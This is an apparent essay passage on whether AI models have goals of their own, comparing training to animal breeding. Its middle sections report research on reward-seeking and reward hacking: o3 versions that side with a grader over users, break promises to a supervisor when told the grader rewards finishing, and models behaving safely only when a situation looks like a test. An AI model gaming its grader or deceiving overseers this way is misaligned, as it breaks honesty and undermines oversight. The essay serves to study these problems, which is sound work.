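| Selection gives functions (Millikan, Kingma) | Undecided | Its parts can have functions, but a function isn't a goal |
| All goals are derived (Dennett) | Yes, if attributing goals is the best way to predict it | Its goals would be derived and real, like ours |
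| Goals need self-maintenance (Nicholson, the enactive critics) | No | It doesn't have to act in order to go on existing |
| Goals come from learning (Dretske, Butlin) | Dretske: no. Butlin's account: yes, after the right kind of reinforcement learning | Only some learning is sensitive to what an action leads to |

A language model fits Katz's definition of an artifact better than a cow does, because it would not exist if nobody had foreseen a use for it. On his view, it therefore has no goals of its own, whatever it does. But that conclusion depends on inferring a lack of goals from having been made for a purpose, an inference the parity argument was meant to block. His view also doesn't account for traits that developers never intended. If a model has only its makers' purposes, an unintended habit has no purpose, however strongly it affects what the model does.

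Training looks like a good source of functions on the selection account. Kingma distinguishes two ways an engineered part can get its function, from the designer's intention or from the success of earlier versions. The second can give a part a function that nobody intended. If a pattern inside a model survived training because it helped produce correct sums, doing sums could be its function even though no engineer knows the pattern exists.

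Kingma concludes that functions in engineering and biology form a continuum, and she leaves open some questions about where life begins and ends. Non-living artifacts make those questions pressing. Language models, like cars, descend from earlier versions through copying and selection, so perhaps their functions aren't biological only because the models aren't alive. It isn't clear why being alive should matter so much in an account that otherwise depends entirely on history. Even if we resolved this, we still wouldn't know whether a model has goals, just as we can't learn an OncoMouse's goals from the function of its tumour.

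Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply similar reasoning to meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they ask whether a language model's internal states are about the world, or whether the text only means something to its readers. They argue that some models' states have meaning of their own, particularly when developers have trained the models further on human feedback. That training ties the states to things outside the text, because people judge the answers partly by whether they are accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think the model needs a body or a camera for this.

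If they are right, a model's state can be about sheep in the way that a dog's is, which answers part of Searle's case against machines. But the model could have such a state without wanting anything to do with sheep. The puzzle about the frog that snaps at small dark things also has a version for models. If the grader passes nearly all the true answers and few others, it is unclear whether training favoured states that track truth or states that track what the grader will pass.

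Dennett's view most easily allows that AI systems have real goals. He counts the goals of the robot that guards its sleeping client as real even though engineers gave it all of them, and he would judge a model in the same way, by how well we can predict it when we treat it as wanting things. We have little reason to treat a model this way if it only completes a sentence, but much more if it works on a program for hours, meets an obstacle and finds another way round. Searle's followers will reply that predicting something well doesn't give it a mind. The parity argument doesn't answer them, because their objection isn't only about who built the thing.

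The most developed case against AI systems having goals comes from the enactive tradition, which grew out of Varela's work and treats the mind as something a living body does. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros test language models against three conditions for being an autonomous agent. The system must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model, which they call a library that talks, fails the first condition because it doesn't make itself and the second because its answers don't affect whether it survives. It partly fails the third because it mostly produces text only after someone types.

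Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* that an organism can set its own goals because it manufactures itself, while an outside agent gives an algorithm both its target and the environment it runs in. Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) traces purposes to the instability of living matter, which forces an organism to keep replacing the material it is made of. On her view, a machine that only holds some quantity steady has nothing comparable at stake.

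Much of this holds up against the parity argument, because a natural object that didn't maintain itself would fail by the same standard. Jaeger's point about outside agents holds up less well, because shepherds supplied part of the collie's target and farmers supply much of its environment. The collie that chases sheep on a cut foot is also a problem for the argument from self-maintenance. If a dog can pursue something that doesn't help it stay alive, then the lack of any need to stay alive doesn't prove that a model pursues nothing. Xenobots, conversely, heal themselves but crawl towards nothing in particular. The enactive critics have a better case that nothing is good or bad for a language model than that it has no goals.

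Dretske thought learning was what made an animal's behaviour its own. Butlin notes that Dretske nonetheless declared genuine artificial intelligence impossible in 1993, on the grounds that intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. This is strange, as Butlin says, because Dretske had himself written about artificial networks that learn. It is also hard to defend now, because developers choose the learning algorithm and the training text but don't write in the connections that result.

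By Butlin's standard, pretraining alone shouldn't produce an agent, because the correct next word is already in the text and the model's guess doesn't affect what it has to predict afterwards. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, by contrast, a model may learn to run the tests before editing the code because running them makes a later success possible, as circling the flock does for a herding program. A model that gives one short answer per question is a less clear case, although each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. On this view, many current systems are agents with goals, though Butlin means agency in a minimal sense that doesn't involve experience or reflection.

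### How traits spread in training

If training can give a model goals, they needn't be the goals its developers wanted. Breeders know this problem, and researchers have begun to study it in AI with mathematics that they borrowed from evolutionary biology. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 for how the average value of any trait changes under selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

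Here z is the trait, w is how many offspring an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with leaving more offspring. The second covers differences between parents and their offspring. The equation holds whether or not the trait is useful. If tame foxes had more white patches than others, breeding from the tame ones would spread the patches.

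*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to the later training of language models. It defines a hitchhiker as a trait that training spreads even though the reward doesn't target it, and tracks such traits in what models write and in their internal activity.

Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and one round of training doubles the weight of the correct ones.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Change in weight | Share after |
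|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 40% | × 2 | 53% |
| Correct and hesitant | 10% | × 2 | 13% |
| Wrong and confident | 20% | × 1 | 13% |
| Wrong and hesitant | 30% | × 1 | 20% |

Confident answers rise from 60% of the total to about 67%, although tone did not affect the grade, because confident answers were more often correct at the start. In the equation, dividing the covariance of 0.1 by the average weight of 1.5 gives the same rise of 0.067. Real training is more complicated because all the answers come from the same parameters, so making one answer more likely can also change the likelihood of answers the model did not produce during training.

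In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research try to identify which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

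Training might spread a habit of working out what the grader wants. A trick for sorting lists earns reward only on tasks that involve sorting, but guessing the grader's preferences can earn it on every task. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes this habit more likely to emerge. In its simplified mathematical model, even a very rare tendency to think about reward comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough. Similarly, a shepherd who tests pups only on sheep could end up with dogs that love chasing sheep, while one who tests them on twenty different jobs might favour dogs that watch the shepherd.

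### Models that aim at the grader

Researchers use "reward-seeker" for a model that works out what will earn reward and acts on it, whereas reward-hacking means getting a high score by doing something the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A program that had learned to steer a boat in a racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward. A model that sees a way to cheat, and holds back only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

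That last model is like the pup that brings in the flock only because it likes circling. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is pursuing the developers' goals or the grader's reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two possibilities by changing what the model believes about its grader.

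The researchers started with harmless questions of style, such as which of two equivalent ways to build a list in a program. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news stories and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred the first style and users preferred the second, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared the code the two copies wrote. If each copy uses the style its own grader prefers over the one its users prefer, its belief about the grader is driving the choice.

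The grader and the users had to have conflicting tastes. In early trials with one authority at a time, models that read about that authority's taste generalized it to the others. The documents also never described how AI models behave, since a model might have copied the behavior described. The team checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the right authority.

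The study mainly tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little over the run.

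Another test examined honesty by letting the model finish its task if it broke a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

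The late version's honesty in the first column is less reassuring than it looks, because the model kept its promises against its developers' apparent wishes. The documents in that condition described OpenAI's leaders as caring more about the task.

These data are better evidence of what a trained system is after than anyone has for a sheepdog. To find out whether an animal wants flies or small dark things, Jonathan Bennett looked at what it does when something is one but not the other. Højmark and colleagues ran this kind of test within one model by changing a single belief. Fodor worried that selection can't favour one desire over another if both lead to the same behaviour. Here training seems to have changed the balance between desires anyway, perhaps because the grader's wishes sometimes differed from the intended task during training.

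The result is limited because the models had no safety training and the tests were mostly about code. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several things a model could pursue that would lead training to favour that model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, though one small project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

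Deliberate cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Such changes may not show up in ordinary scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, performance on the normal task held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common.

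Developers can also train directly for good character. OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, built realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction, and rewarded models for showing them. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains lasted when people tried to undermine them. These results are encouraging, as Belyaev's results with foxes were. But a reward-seeker that recognized the benchmarks would also do well on them, so it would be useful to run Højmark's test on these models.

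### Domestication as a guide to alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Two alignment researchers have drawn different lessons from evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), argues that training a system on a precise target doesn't give the system that target as its own goal. Natural selection applied a single, simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, for a very long time, yet humans don't care about it as such, and they invented contraception once their circumstances changed. He expects powerful AI to depart from its training target in a similar way, with far worse results.

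Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape it. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy and supports a much more tentative conclusion. If humans were being bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), he finds it quite plausible that they would be both across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at abilities very far beyond ours.

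Yudkowsky had written about artificial selection much earlier, though not in answer to Christiano. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) describes how the biologist Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for small populations. The resulting beetles ate one another's eggs and larvae, rather than restraining their breeding as one might have hoped. Yudkowsky concluded that selection produces its results by whatever means are available, which may not be the means we would like.

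The breeding experiments give each of them some support. Belyaev's foxes became friendly to people, so Christiano is right that a patient breeder who tests for the right thing can change an animal's character. But the same foxes snarled at one another, and if Muir had counted each hen's eggs instead of judging whole cages, he might have bred hens that bullied their cagemates. Much depends on Christiano's condition that breeders select for friendliness itself. The o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied rewarded capability, so it was closer to breeding dogs for how much work they do.

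Domestication is a poor guide to AI in at least two further respects. First, a language model can have read about its own training, whereas a collie doesn't know how the shepherd chooses which dogs to breed. A reward-seeker acts on what it believes about the criterion, so the better it understands the test, the less anyone can learn from its passing. Second, no breeder has produced an animal more capable than the breeder. Yudkowsky's main fear concerns systems whose abilities go well beyond those they had in training, and dogs and foxes provide no evidence for or against that fear.

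Developers have some advantages over shepherds. They can copy a model, change one belief and compare the copies in an afternoon, and they can examine the model's internal workings while it acts. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing models by the separate computations that training strengthens or weakens, instead of by a single goal. A similar approach would make sense for dogs, in which stalking and chasing can change independently.

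### Ownership, safety and moral status

An AI system's safety depends on what it will do, including in situations where nobody has tested it, and not on whether its goals are its own or borrowed. A family's old Labrador has plenty of goals of its own and is no threat to anyone. A guided missile has only the goals people gave it, and it is dangerous when it does exactly what they wanted. Højmark's late version of o3 would be equally worrying whether we called its interest in the grader its own goal or a by-product of its makers' choices.

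Developers are still responsible for how a model behaves, even if the model's goals are its own. If a model breaks promises because training made it care about its score, the people who chose the training are partly to blame, just as breeders are partly to blame for collies that run until they collapse.

Whether a system matters morally is a separate question from whether it has goals. Holm was willing to say that a hurricane has interests, but he didn't think we owed it anything. A model could have goals in Butlin's minimal sense and feel nothing, and many philosophers would then say that nobody is wronged when its goals go unmet. A creature could also suffer while having hardly any goals, and its suffering would still matter morally.

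We judge whether animals suffer by looking at their behaviour, their nervous systems and their kinship with us. A language model has no nervous system or kinship with us, but it readily produces reports of mental states. DiFrisco said that we could test whether organisms devise their own goals only if they could make such reports. In Zhong's experiment, the original model said no every time it was asked whether it was conscious, had feelings or was suffering. After 600 steps of rewarding itself, many versions claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, and a few claimed to suffer, but many of them had also started answering yes to almost any question.
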